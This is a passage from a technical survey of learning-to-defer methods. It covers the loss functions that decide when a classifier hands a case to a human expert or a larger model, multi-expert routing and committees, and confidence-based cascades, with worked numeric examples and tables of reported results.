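| 5 | 55 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 90.4 |
| 7 | 73 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| 9 | 91 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 95.1 |

With the mixture loss, the system almost never deferred to an expert who knew fewer than eight classes. The network memorised the training images, so its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, and the rejector learned to choose the classifier over the expert. The mixture loss's figure for an expert who knew nine classes comes from midway through training, because by the end the system had stopped deferring to that expert as well.

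The column $\alpha=0.5$ uses a modified cross-entropy loss that multiplies the label term by $\alpha$ whenever the expert is right. The version that did well in the two-group simulation used $\alpha=0$, but the loss is Bayes consistent only at $\alpha=1$. Suppose the top posterior is 0.9, the expert is right 60% of the time, and the expert's mistakes are independent of the label. With $\alpha=0$, the label's weight is $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, against 0.6 for deferral, so the system defers even though the expert is less accurate than the classifier. Yet in this experiment $\alpha=0.5$ gave higher accuracy than the consistent loss for every expert who knew between one and nine classes. These experts were perfect on the classes they knew and guessed on the others, so a stronger preference for deferring when the expert was right did little harm.

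With 2,000 training images, joint training outperformed separate training by nearly eight points, but it deferred 64% of the test images to the expert, compared with 27% for separate training. The experiment assigned no penalty to the expert's work.

### Reading the expert's accuracy from the output

An operator may want the system to report how likely the expert is to be right, for instance to decide whether a case needs a second reader. With the cross-entropy loss, solving $p_\perp=\pi/(1+\pi)$ for $\pi$ gives

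$$\pi = \frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}.$$

A $p_\perp$ of 0.444 implies an accuracy of 80%, but a $p_\perp$ of 0.6 implies an impossible accuracy of 150%. At the true minimum, $p_\perp$ never exceeds 0.5, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit, and a network trained on finite data can exceed it. The conversion also magnifies small errors. If $p_\perp$ is 0.474 instead of 0.444, the implied accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The decision to defer may still be right, because it depends only on which output is largest.

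Verma and Nalisnick (2022) removed this problem by replacing the shared softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no predictions: whether each label is the true one, and whether the expert is right. With the logistic loss $\Phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, their one-versus-all loss is

$$L_{OvA} = \Phi(g_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\Phi(-g_k) + \begin{cases}\Phi(g_\perp) & \text{if } h=y\\ \Phi(-g_\perp) & \text{if } h\neq y\end{cases}$$

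where the sum covers the wrong labels. The function $1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns each score into a probability. At the minimum, these probabilities are the posteriors and the expert's accuracy, so the earlier example gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, and the system again defers. The deferral output always lies between 0 and 1. The label outputs of a trained network may not sum to 1, however, and a number in the right range can still be badly calibrated.

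A later repair keeps the softmax. Mao and colleagues credit Cao and colleagues (2023) with an asymmetric version that gives valid probabilities. The label outputs use an ordinary softmax over the $K$ labels, and the deferral output is

$$p_\perp = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k} - \max_k e^{g_k}}.$$

Removing the largest label term from the deferral output's denominator lets that output take any value between 0 and 1. Training adds a binary loss for whether the expert is right. If the exponentiated scores in the example are 7 and 3 for the labels and 12 for deferral, the label outputs are 7/10 and 3/10, and the deferral output is $12/(12+3)=0.8$. The deferral output exceeds the top label output exactly when $g_\perp$ exceeds the top label score, so the system can compare either the scores or the probabilities.

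### Good experts, fees and underfitting

The cross-entropy loss can also leave the classifier undertrained. Suppose a film's label is certain and the expert is right on 95% of such films. The best outputs are $1/1.95=0.513$ for the label and $0.95/1.95=0.487$ for deferral. Ordinary training would push the label's output towards 1, but training with this loss pushes it down once it exceeds 0.513. Because the two outputs are so close, a small estimation error can send the film to the expert.

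A fixed penalty for deferring can make this much worse. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each action by how far its penalty falls below the largest one. Suppose a task has 100 labels, the fixed penalty is 0.1 and the expert is wrong on a given case. Deferring then has a total penalty of 1.1 (0.1 plus 1 for the expert's error), a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and the right label has none. The right label therefore gets a weight of 1.1, and each of the 99 wrong labels gets 0.1, or 9.9 in total. The loss is lowest when the network puts only 10% of its output on the right label and 90% on wrong ones. The right label still has the largest output, so the loss remains Bayes-consistent, but the training signal for that label is weak.

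Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) addressed such underfitting with post-hoc methods, another name for two-stage training. The fee is then used only when the system compares the classifier's expected loss with the expert's, so it can't weaken the classifier's training. However, the classifier no longer specialises in the cases it keeps.

Soen and colleagues recently derived a family of losses for this post-hoc step. For a fixed model, they define an ideal distribution of cases, which makes the model's loss low without moving too far from the real data. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how costly it is to move away, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution multiplies the frequency of each $x$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-\epsilon(x)/\gamma}$, where $\epsilon(x)$ is the model's expected loss on $x$. The expert has an ideal distribution too, and up to a constant the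 ratio between the two is

$$\rho(x) = e^{-(\epsilon_f(x)-\epsilon_h(x))/\gamma}.$$

The system defers when $\rho(x)$ is below a threshold. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of certain films, the expert is wrong on 20% of them, and $\gamma=0.1$, the ratio is $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$, so these films are much more typical of the expert's ideal distribution. Thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding the difference in expected loss, which is the optimal rule for a fixed classifier.

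Soen and colleagues learn the ratio by training a scorer to distinguish between cases from the two ideal distributions. They prefer to reweight cases and labels together because this is easier to compute, although it doesn't reproduce the optimal rule exactly. An operator can change the deferral rate without retraining by moving the threshold. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common baselines and more robust across different kinds of data corruption.

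### When a perfect pair exists

Bayes consistency offers no guarantee for a restricted model class, such as linear models. Realizable H-consistency guarantees that minimising the surrogate loss within the class finds a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, but only if the class contains such a pair.

Mozannar and colleagues prove with four groups of cases that the cross-entropy loss lacks this property. The shares below are one choice for which their proof works.

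| Group | Share of cases | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 37.5% | 0 | right |
| R1 | 25% | 1 | wrong |
| R2 | 12.5% | 0 | wrong |
| R3 | 25% | 2 | wrong |

In the restricted model class, each score can be high in only one group. The perfect solution defers R0 and uses the score for label 0 on R2. But the cross-entropy loss includes $-\log p_y$ even for deferred cases, so it penalises a low output for label 0 on R0. Because R0 is three times as large as R2, making the score for label 0 high on R0 instead of R2 lowers the total loss. The system then has no useful score for R2 and has to guess there. The one-versus-all loss and the asymmetric softmax also lack realizable H-consistency. The asymmetric softmax fails on the same four groups because its label outputs must fit the deferred cases too.

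Mozannar and colleagues avoid this with a loss they call RealizableSurrogate:

$$L_{RS} = -2\log\left(p_y + \mathbf{1}\{h=y\}\,p_\perp\right).$$

The loss is zero whenever the network puts all its output on correct actions. When the expert is right, both the true label and deferral are correct, so any split between them gives zero loss. In the four-group example, the system can defer R0 without also having to label it.

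The proof works for any model class in which multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another member of the class. This includes linear models and many neural networks. If a perfect pair exists, multiplying its scores by larger and larger constants pushes the output of a correct action towards 1 and the loss towards 0. Since the loss is never smaller than the deferral loss, a pair with zero loss makes no errors. However, $L_{RS}$ isn't convex, so an optimiser could get stuck. Mozannar and colleagues note that a convex loss with the same guarantee for linear models would contradict their hardness result. In their experiments on data where a perfect pair exists, gradient descent still reached zero training error.

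The mixture loss also has realizable H-consistency, by a similar scaling argument. When Mozannar and colleagues tested the methods on one synthetic dataset where a perfect classifier-rejector pair existed, the mixture loss reached 99.2% accuracy, RealizableSurrogate reached 97.9%, and the other methods scored between 87.0% and 91.8%. The mixture loss result is an exception to their statement that all earlier methods failed to find a nearly perfect pair.

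### Combining the two guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is Bayes-consistent. Mao and colleagues approached the question by rewriting the deferral loss. If $c$ is the cost of deferring a case, between 0 and 1, the deferral loss equals

$$c\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action}\neq y\} + (1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action}\neq y \text{ and action}\neq\perp\}.$$

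A correct label makes both terms zero, a wrong label gives $c+(1-c)=1$, and deferral gives $c$. Replacing the two indicators with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the outputs gives a family of surrogates:

$$L_\Psi = c\,\Psi(p_y) + (1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp).$$

If $c$ is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, setting $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives RealizableSurrogate, apart from the factor of 2. Mao and colleagues prove that the family is realizable H-consistent under mild conditions on $\Psi$. They also state that RealizableSurrogate is Bayes-consistent, but small examples suggest this claim is too strong.

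In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with the same features, 70 have label A and 30 have label B. The expert is right on 50 of the A cases and 22 of the B cases, or 72% overall. Answering A is right on 70%, so the system should defer. But the outputs that minimise RealizableSurrogate are 0.476 for A, 0.138 for B and 0.386 for deferral, so the system answers A.

Mao and colleagues model the expert as a fixed function of the features, which rules out this example. But even with a fixed expert, minimizing the surrogate can produce a suboptimal system when there are three labels. Suppose the posteriors are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the expert always gives the first label. The loss depends only on the sum of the outputs for the first label and deferral, which should be 0.40. If the network splits that sum equally, both outputs are 0.20, and the system picks the second label at 0.35. The surrogate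 is at its minimum, but the system's error rate is 65% instead of 60%.

Another member of the family, $\Psi(t)=1-t$, avoids both failures. Mao and colleagues list it among the choices whose guarantees hold for any cost function. With no fee, its expected value is

$$1-\sum_k\eta_k p_k-\pi p_\perp,$$

which is the system's error rate if it chooses actions at random according to the outputs. The minimum puts all the output on the action most likely to be right, so the loss is Bayes-consistent. If a perfect pair exists, the scaling argument again drives the loss to zero. But this loss can be slow to train. If the expert is wrong and the true label's output is only 0.01, the gradient for that label's score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the logarithmic loss, so the network learns little from its worst mistakes.

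### Guarantees and measured accuracy

The table compares the losses by property. The last column averages the accuracies that Mozannar and colleagues report for nine tasks with real human answers. The tasks come from five datasets, which cover photographs, offensive language, reoffending and chest X-rays.

| Loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable H-consistent | Convex | Deferral output gives expert's accuracy | Mean accuracy |
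|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | no | yes | no | no | 83.6% |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | yes | yes, but can exceed 1 | 85.4% |
| One-versus-all | yes | no | yes | yes | 86.1% |
| Asymmetric softmax | yes | no | no | yes | not tested |
| RealizableSurrogate | claimed, but see the examples above | yes | no | no | 86.5% |
| $L_\Psi$ with $\Psi(t)=1-t$ | yes | yes | no | no | not tested |

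Two simpler methods did about as well as the joint losses. Training the classifier first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's accuracy averaged 86.2%. Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence was below a single threshold, chosen to maximise system accuracy on validation data, averaged 86.6%, slightly more than any of the joint losses. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence comparison first, and recommend RealizableSurrogate more broadly for maximising accuracy, especially when the model has to be small. With a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 and simulated experts, RealizableSurrogate beat the next-best method by 0.8 points on average and by up to 2.8.

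The guarantees do not fully apply to the losses used to get these results. Mozannar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ in the cross-entropy loss. For RealizableSurrogate, they tuned the weight of an extra term that trains the classifier on every case, and this term removes realizable H-consistency. All the guarantees also assume that training minimises the expected loss. A network that memorises its training data can end up far from that minimum, as happened with the mixture loss on CIFAR-10.

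Limited data are also a problem, because a good expert makes few mistakes to learn from. Mozannar and colleagues' error bound for the integer program shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases on which the expert is wrong. If an expert errs on 5% of 10,000 cases, there are only 500 such cases. Small test sets also make it hard to rank the losses. Four of the nine tasks use the same 1,200 photographs with different amounts of noise, and each test split holds 240 of them, so one percentage point is two or three photographs. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method beat the human readers alone, and RealizableSurrogate learned to defer to them.

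## Choosing among several experts

A system with several experts has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. The optimal rule picks the party with the lowest expected loss, fee included. Let $e_0(x)$ be the classifier's probability of error on a case with features $x$, $e_j(x)$ that of expert $j$, and $\beta_j$ the expert's fee, with $\beta_0=0$ for the classifier. The case should go to

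$$\arg\min_j\,[e_j(x)+\beta_j].$$

Suppose the screening programme can send a film to a general radiologist, a chest specialist or a panel, at fees of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. The unit is the loss from one error, so if an error costs €5,000, the general radiologist costs €100 per film. Each cell below gives the probability of error plus the fee, in hundredths.

| Film | Model | General radiologist | Specialist | Panel | Best choice |
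|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 12 = 14 | model |
| Old scarring | 25 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 5 + 12 = 17 | general radiologist |
| Faint shadow | 30 | 28 + 2 = 30 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 8 + 12 = 20 | specialist |
| Rare pattern | 45 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 10 + 12 = 22 | panel |

The panel is the most accurate on every kind of film, so without fees it would read them all. With fees, it reads only films with rare patterns. The general radiologist is never the most accurate but is the best choice for scarring, because the specialist is two points more accurate there but has a fee three points higher. The rule assumes that each expert can take any number of films.

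### One output per expert

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended the cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses to several experts. A network for $K$ labels and $J$ experts has $K+J$ outputs, and the system predicts the label or defers to the expert with the largest output.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derived a more general loss. Let $c_j$ be the full cost of asking expert $j$ about a case, for example $\alpha_j$ if the expert is wrong, plus the fee $\beta_j$. Apart from a term that no decision can change, the deferral loss equals

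$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{action}\neq y\}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action}\neq\perp_j\}.$$

This is a weighted count of errors in an ordinary classification problem with $K+J$ labels, so a standard classification loss can replace each indicator. The logistic loss gives

$$L=-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\log p_{\perp j}.$$

An expert who is right and charges nothing gets a weight of 1, and one who is right and charges 0.12 gets 0.88. Without fees, the loss is the softmax loss of Verma and colleagues. The costs must lie between 0 and 1, but a wrong answer from the panel costs 1.12 in the table. The operator would have to lower the panel's $\alpha_j$ to 0.88, which slightly changes the problem.

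Both papers prove Bayes consistency, but the softmax version makes each expert's estimated accuracy depend on all the others. If $\pi_j$ is the probability that expert $j$ is right, the best outputs without fees are the posteriors and the $\pi_j$, all divided by $1+\sum_i\pi_i$. Solving for one expert's accuracy gives

$$\pi_j=\frac{p_{\perp j}}{1-\sum_i p_{\perp i}}.$$

If three experts are each right 80% of the time, each deferral output should be 0.235. If one output is 0.05 too high, the implied accuracy of the other two experts rises from 80% to 96%.

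Verma and colleagues compared the softmax and one-versus-all systems on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three improved, the softmax system's calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step, while the one-versus-all system estimated that expert's accuracy well throughout. In tests on skin lesions and galaxy images with up to ten simulated experts, the softmax system sometimes did worse than a classifier alone, but the one-versus-all system never did.

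### When several experts are right

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding experts often lowers accuracy, even though the optimal system can ignore the new ones. They attribute this to the divisor $1+\sum_i\pi_i$, which grows as experts are added. In the earlier example with one expert who is right 80% of the time, the label outputs were 0.39 and 0.17. With 20 such experts, they are 0.041 and 0.018. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.02, so the network can easily learn the wrong label.

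Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, describe a related problem with the gradients. The cross-entropy loss has one term for the true label and one for each expert who is right. If six of eight experts are right on a film, that film gets seven times the weight of one that all eight get wrong. Films that most experts read correctly tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of expert hardly matters.

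Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right on each training case. The sum in the divisor then becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, which never exceeds 1. The table gives system error in percent, averaged over three runs. The ImageNet experts are simulated and specialise in different dog breeds, while those for MiceBone, another image dataset, are real people.

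| Training loss | ImageNet, 4 experts | ImageNet, 20 experts | MiceBone, 2 experts | MiceBone, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 48.0 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| One-versus-all | 45.8 | 66.6 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
| PiCCE with cross-entropy | 42.1 | 41.3 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| PiCCE with one-versus-all | 42.4 | 42.3 | 14.1 | 13.0 |

The shrinking gap can't fully explain these results. The one-versus-all loss deteriorates most on ImageNet, even though its outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total and, at its minimum, the label outputs equal the posteriors for any number of experts. Perhaps the label terms also have less influence on training as experts are added, because the expert terms train the same network.

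PiCCE can suppress good experts. When two experts are right, it raises the score of the one already ahead, and the shared softmax pushes the other's score down. Montreuil and colleagues note that a small random lead at the start of training can therefore become permanent. In their simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent if the best expert always adds more than any other expert to the chance that someone in the pool is right.

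Montreuil and colleagues instead separate the labels from the experts. A softmax over the labels alone gives $p_k$, and each expert has a separate yes-or-no output $u_j$ for whether that expert is right:

$$L=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\right].$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the total weight of the expert terms. When the loss is minimized, the outputs $p_k$ equal the posteriors and the outputs $u_j$ equal the experts' accuracies. The system defers to the expert with the highest $u_j$ if that value exceeds the highest $p_k$. In the specialist simulation, a system trained with this loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

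On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 largely redundant simulated experts, the new loss kept system accuracy at about 92%, against 91% for a classifier alone. PiCCE stayed at about 86%, and the asymmetric softmax fell from 86% to 78% as the number of experts grew. On a forest-cover task with five trained models as experts, the system reached 93.4%, but the paper reports 94.1% for its classifier. If the 94.1% covers all test cases, deferring lowered accuracy.

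The paper also claims the first multi-expert error bound that doesn't grow with the number of experts, $J$. The bound's constant is $\max\{2\sqrt2,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}$, so it stays fixed as $J$ grows only if $\lambda$ grows in proportion. With $\lambda=1$ and 32 experts, the constant is 8, about the same as the 8.1 that Montreuil and colleagues give for cross-entropy.

Apart from the shared training, the method resembles the older baseline, which predicts the label and the expert's correctness separately. The method's classifier trains on every case, so it can't specialise in the cases it doesn't defer, as in the earlier two-group example.

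### Guarantees for one-stage and two-stage routing

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) sought a guarantee that allows such specialisation in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. They extended the $L_\Psi$ family to several experts. If $m$ experts are right on a case and there are no fees, their one-stage loss is

$$L_\Psi=(1-m)\,\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j:\,h_j=y}\Psi(p_y+p_{\perp j}).$$

They prove realizable H-consistency for model classes that allow scaling, provided that $\Psi(t)$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. This condition excludes the logarithm, which worked with one expert. When two experts are right, $1-m$ is $-1$, so the network could lower a logarithmic loss without limit by pushing the true label's output towards zero.

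With $\Psi(t)=1-t$, the formula simplifies to the total output on wrong actions:

$$L=1-p_y-\sum_{j:\,h_j=y}p_{\perp j}.$$

Mao and colleagues also prove an H-consistency bound for this version, but the loss did badly when Montreuil and colleagues compared it with their own. On CIFAR-10, its system accuracy was 70.3% with every pool size, and its classifier was right on about one image in ten, no better than guessing. On the forest-cover task, the system deferred every case. The loss treats any correct expert as equivalent to the true label, and it has the same weak gradient as the single-expert version.

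In the two-stage version, the fixed classifier counts as one of the experts. Earlier two-stage losses were realizable H-consistent only for constant costs, so this guarantee did not cover costs that depend on whether the expert is right. Mao and colleagues' new losses remove that restriction and have all three guarantees (Bayes consistency, realizable H-consistency and an H-consistency bound). The proofs cover two experts in general but need additional assumptions for more than two. For both versions, the paper also proves stronger bounds when cases with nearly tied options are rare.

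### Asking more than one expert

Top-$k$ deferral sends a case to several parties at once. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) puts labels and experts in a single list and scores the system by the sum of the costs of the $k$ entries it picks. In the training loss, each entry's weight is the total cost of all the others, so the lowest-cost entry gets the largest weight. The network therefore learns a ranking that works for any $k$ without retraining. Another version chooses $k$ separately for each case. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) also lists a two-stage form.

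Minimising the summed cost selects the $k$ experts with the lowest individual costs, who may not make the best committee. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of films but always make the same mistakes. Their majority vote is also right on 80%. If two readers with 75% accuracy and independent errors replace two of them, the majority is right on 86%. The summed cost is still lower for the original three.

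Adding a second expert may not improve accuracy. Suppose two readers answer a yes-or-no question about each film, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of films, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. Choosing at random when they disagree gives 64 + 16 = 80% accuracy, the same as one reader. A third independent reader of equal skill can break the ties, which raises accuracy to 89.6%. If the third reads only the disputed films, each film needs an average of 1.32 more readings than with one reader. The extra readings are worth buying if each costs less than 0.096/1.32, or about 0.073, times the cost of an error.

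Correlated errors reduce this gain. Suppose all three readers are right or wrong together on a share $\rho$ of films, and their errors are independent on the rest. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two readers' errors.

| Correlation | Majority right | First two disagree | Highest fee worth paying per extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 32% | 0.073 |
| 0.25 | 87.2% | 24% | 0.058 |
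| 0.5 | 84.8% | 16% | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 82.4% | 8% | 0.022 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | 0 |

With a fee of 0.05, the extra readings are worthwhile when the correlation between the readers' errors is 0.25, but not when it is 0.5. At 0.5, the second reader is wrong on 60% of the films that the first gets wrong, and on 10% of the others. Agreement between the first two readers is also less reliable, since they are wrong on 14% of the films they agree on, compared with 6% if their errors are independent.

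Verma and colleagues let the size of the committee vary from case to case. They use held-out cases to set a threshold on each expert's estimated accuracy, aiming to include the best expert at least 90% of the time. Every expert above the threshold then votes. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten simulated experts, these committees reached about 90% accuracy when only one or two experts were reliable, while a vote among the five highest-rated experts stayed below 80%. With three or more reliable experts, both methods did equally well, because three votes are a majority of five. The 90% target covers only the best expert's inclusion on the committee, where the other members can still outvote that expert.

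### Choosing the advice along with the expert

An expert's accuracy can depend on what information comes with the case. Suppose one radiologist has an error probability of 0.20 without the patient's history and 0.18 with it, while another has 0.25 without it and 0.08 with it. Each error counts as a loss of 1, and retrieving the history adds 0.05. A system that starts by choosing the radiologist who is more accurate without the history will pick the first one. It will then skip the history, because retrieving it would raise the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.23. Sending the history to the second radiologist would give an expected loss of 0.13.

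Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that the optimal system finds the best source of advice for each expert, which may be none, and then picks the expert with the lowest resulting cost. They also show that a system can pick the wrong expert if it is trained by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice. In their example, expert 1 costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 costs 0.20 either way, so the best choice is expert 1 without advice. But with exponential losses, an expert that costs $u$ without advice and $v$ with it contributes $2\sqrt{uv}$ to the training loss, even with the best advice score. The cost of advice that the optimal system would not use raises this to 0.60 for expert 1, compared with 0.40 for expert 2, so the trained system picks expert 2.

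Their own method uses one expert without advice as a reference. For every combination of expert and advice, it learns one error probability for cases the reference gets right and another for those it gets wrong. If these are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the combination's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The system then adds the fees and picks the combination with the lowest total. The reference's answer is available for every training case, so even cases without paid advice help train the system.

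Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking with retrieved passages and on fraud detection with extra transaction data, using trained models as experts. They compared it with a single cross-entropy loss over all combinations. At one setting of the fees for each task, their method's average loss including fees was 0.576 against the baseline's 0.584 for fact-checking, and 0.253 against 0.258 for fraud detection. These gains are small, and the researchers measured them on development data they also used to choose settings. With a budget of 8,000 paid pieces of advice for training on the fraud task, spreading the advice over more cases gave a loss of 0.256, compared with 0.263 for collecting all four kinds on fewer cases.

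### Experts the system has never seen

All these losses assume a fixed list of experts, so the network has no output for a radiologist who joins after training. Tailor and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Learning to Defer to a Population*. In addition to the case at hand, their rejector takes a small set of cases with the true labels and the new expert's answers. It is trained on many different experts so that it learns to infer an expert's skill from such a set. One version uses attention to give more weight to examples that resemble the case at hand.

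Data from other experts help because a few cases are weak evidence about one person. Suppose experts average 80% accuracy and their accuracies follow a Beta(16, 4) distribution, which counts as much as 20 earlier cases with 16 right answers. If a new radiologist reads 9 of 10 films correctly, the estimated accuracy is (16 + 9)/(20 + 10), or 83%. If the classifier is right on 85% of such films, the system would defer based on the radiologist's raw score of 90%, but would keep the film based on the combined estimate. If the radiologist goes on to read 36 of 40 correctly, the estimate rises to 87%, and the system should defer.

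This calculation treats all films alike. If only two of the ten examples show a faint shadow, the estimate for that kind of film depends mostly on the population average, which can be badly wrong for a specialist. A hospital should therefore choose examples from the kinds of film where the decision to defer is close.

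## Cascades that pass hard cases to a larger model

The expert in a deferral system can also be another model. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and the system either uses that answer or passes the case to a larger model. A cascade can have several stages, and the last one may be a person.

Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of compute per case and is right on 85% of cases, while a large one uses 20 units and is right on 95%. The system sends the large model the 30% of cases where the small model is least confident. The small model runs on every case, so the average compute per case is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units.

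| Cases | Share | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the small model | 70% | 94% | 98% |
| Passed on | 30% | 64% | 88% |

The small model answers 70% of cases with 94% accuracy, and the large model answers the other 30% with 88% accuracy, so the cascade is right on 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 88 = 92.2% of cases. It costs 65% less than using the large model alone and is 2.8 percentage points less accurate. Passing on a random 30% of cases would cost the same, but overall accuracy would be only 88%.

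A router chooses a model from the question alone. If it sent the same 30% of cases to the larger model as the cascade does, the average cost would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units, and no user would have to wait for two models in turn. But a router can't use the small model's answer or confidence, so it may divide the cases less well.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, apply the optimal deferral rule to two fixed models. With $h_1$ for the small model, $h_2$ for the large one and $c$ for the extra cost of running $h_2$, measured in errors, the system should pass a case on when

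$$P(h_2(X)=Y \mid X=x) - P(h_1(X)=Y \mid X=x) > c.$$

A confidence threshold uses only the second probability, the small model's chance of being right. It still does as well as the best rule if ranking cases by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by the small model's advantage over the large model. This holds when the large model is equally accurate on every case. It also holds in the table, where the large model is less accurate on the cases it receives than on the others, but beats the small model by 24 points on those cases and by four on the others.

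Confidence fails when the small model's doubts are a poor guide to where the large model would help. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three such situations with image classifiers:

- **A specialised large model.** The second model trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet but on only a few percent of the other pictures. A confidence threshold sent it pictures of other things, on which it was often worse than the first model.
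- **Noisy labels.** Some classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had random training labels. Both models did badly on these classes, so passing such images on wasted computation.
- **Shifted data.** Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the small model's confidence did not reveal.

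In the example, passing on cases with noisy labels can add cost without improving accuracy. Suppose ten of the 30 cases passed on have noisy labels, and each model is right on 64% of them. On the other 20, the small model is also right on 64%, but the large one is always right. Leaving the ten noisy cases with the small model would keep accuracy at 92.2% and cut the cost from 7 units to 5. A confidence threshold can't separate the two kinds of case, because the small model's confidence is the same for both.

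### Learning where the large model helps

A post-hoc rejector learns when to defer after both models are fixed. It learns from the large model's past results, so the large model doesn't have to run on every new case. The developer runs both models on held-out labelled cases and gives each case a target of +1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small one is, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this target from the small model's full list of probabilities. For each kind of case, the average target equals the difference in the optimal rule. In the example, the average is 0 for the noisy cases and 0.36 for the other 20, so the rejector can tell the two groups apart if the small model's probabilities for them differ anywhere in the list.

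Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such rejectors worked better than confidence in all three situations, but improved on it little when both models were generalists trained on clean data. The rejectors can also overfit. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures as well, its advantage was harder to predict, and a rejector with only two small hidden layers did well on its training cases but poorly on new ones.

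A cascade's thresholds can also be set to provide a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) accepts an answer only if a conformal prediction set contains a single label, and otherwise passes the case on. With $K$ stages and an error budget of $\alpha$ for each, the final set contains the true label with probability at least $1-K\alpha$, or 90% for two stages at 5%. The last stage may return several labels, so the guarantee does not limit the error rate of single answers. The paper contrasts its method with C3PO, an earlier method that limits the probability of exceeding a cost budget.

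### One score for a whole written answer

A classifier gives one probability for its label, but a language model gives one for each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which penalises long answers. A five-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.33, while a 40-token answer with 0.97 per token scores only 0.30, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If an answer has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and a one-token name with 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.91.

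In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found that using summed log-probability to choose which French-to-English translations to pass to a larger model sent on too many long ones. Using the average log-probability sent on too many short ones, partly because the model tended to be least certain about the first few tokens. Length was still of some use in making the choice, since the longest translations were often repetitive.

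Gupta and colleagues therefore also used quantiles of the token probabilities. The lowest probability caught repetition and unknown symbols, while a high quantile picked out short, uncertain answers. No single quantile worked best everywhere, so they trained a small network to combine several quantiles, the sum and the average. The table gives the percentage change, relative to random deferral, in the area under the curve of answer quality against deferral rate.

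| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +15.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +10.4 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | +5.2 |

The learned combination is the most reliable but not always the best. Adding signals from the large model's first layer raised the trivia gain to 19.6%, but this requires running part of that model. All these results come from FLAN-T5, an old model family.

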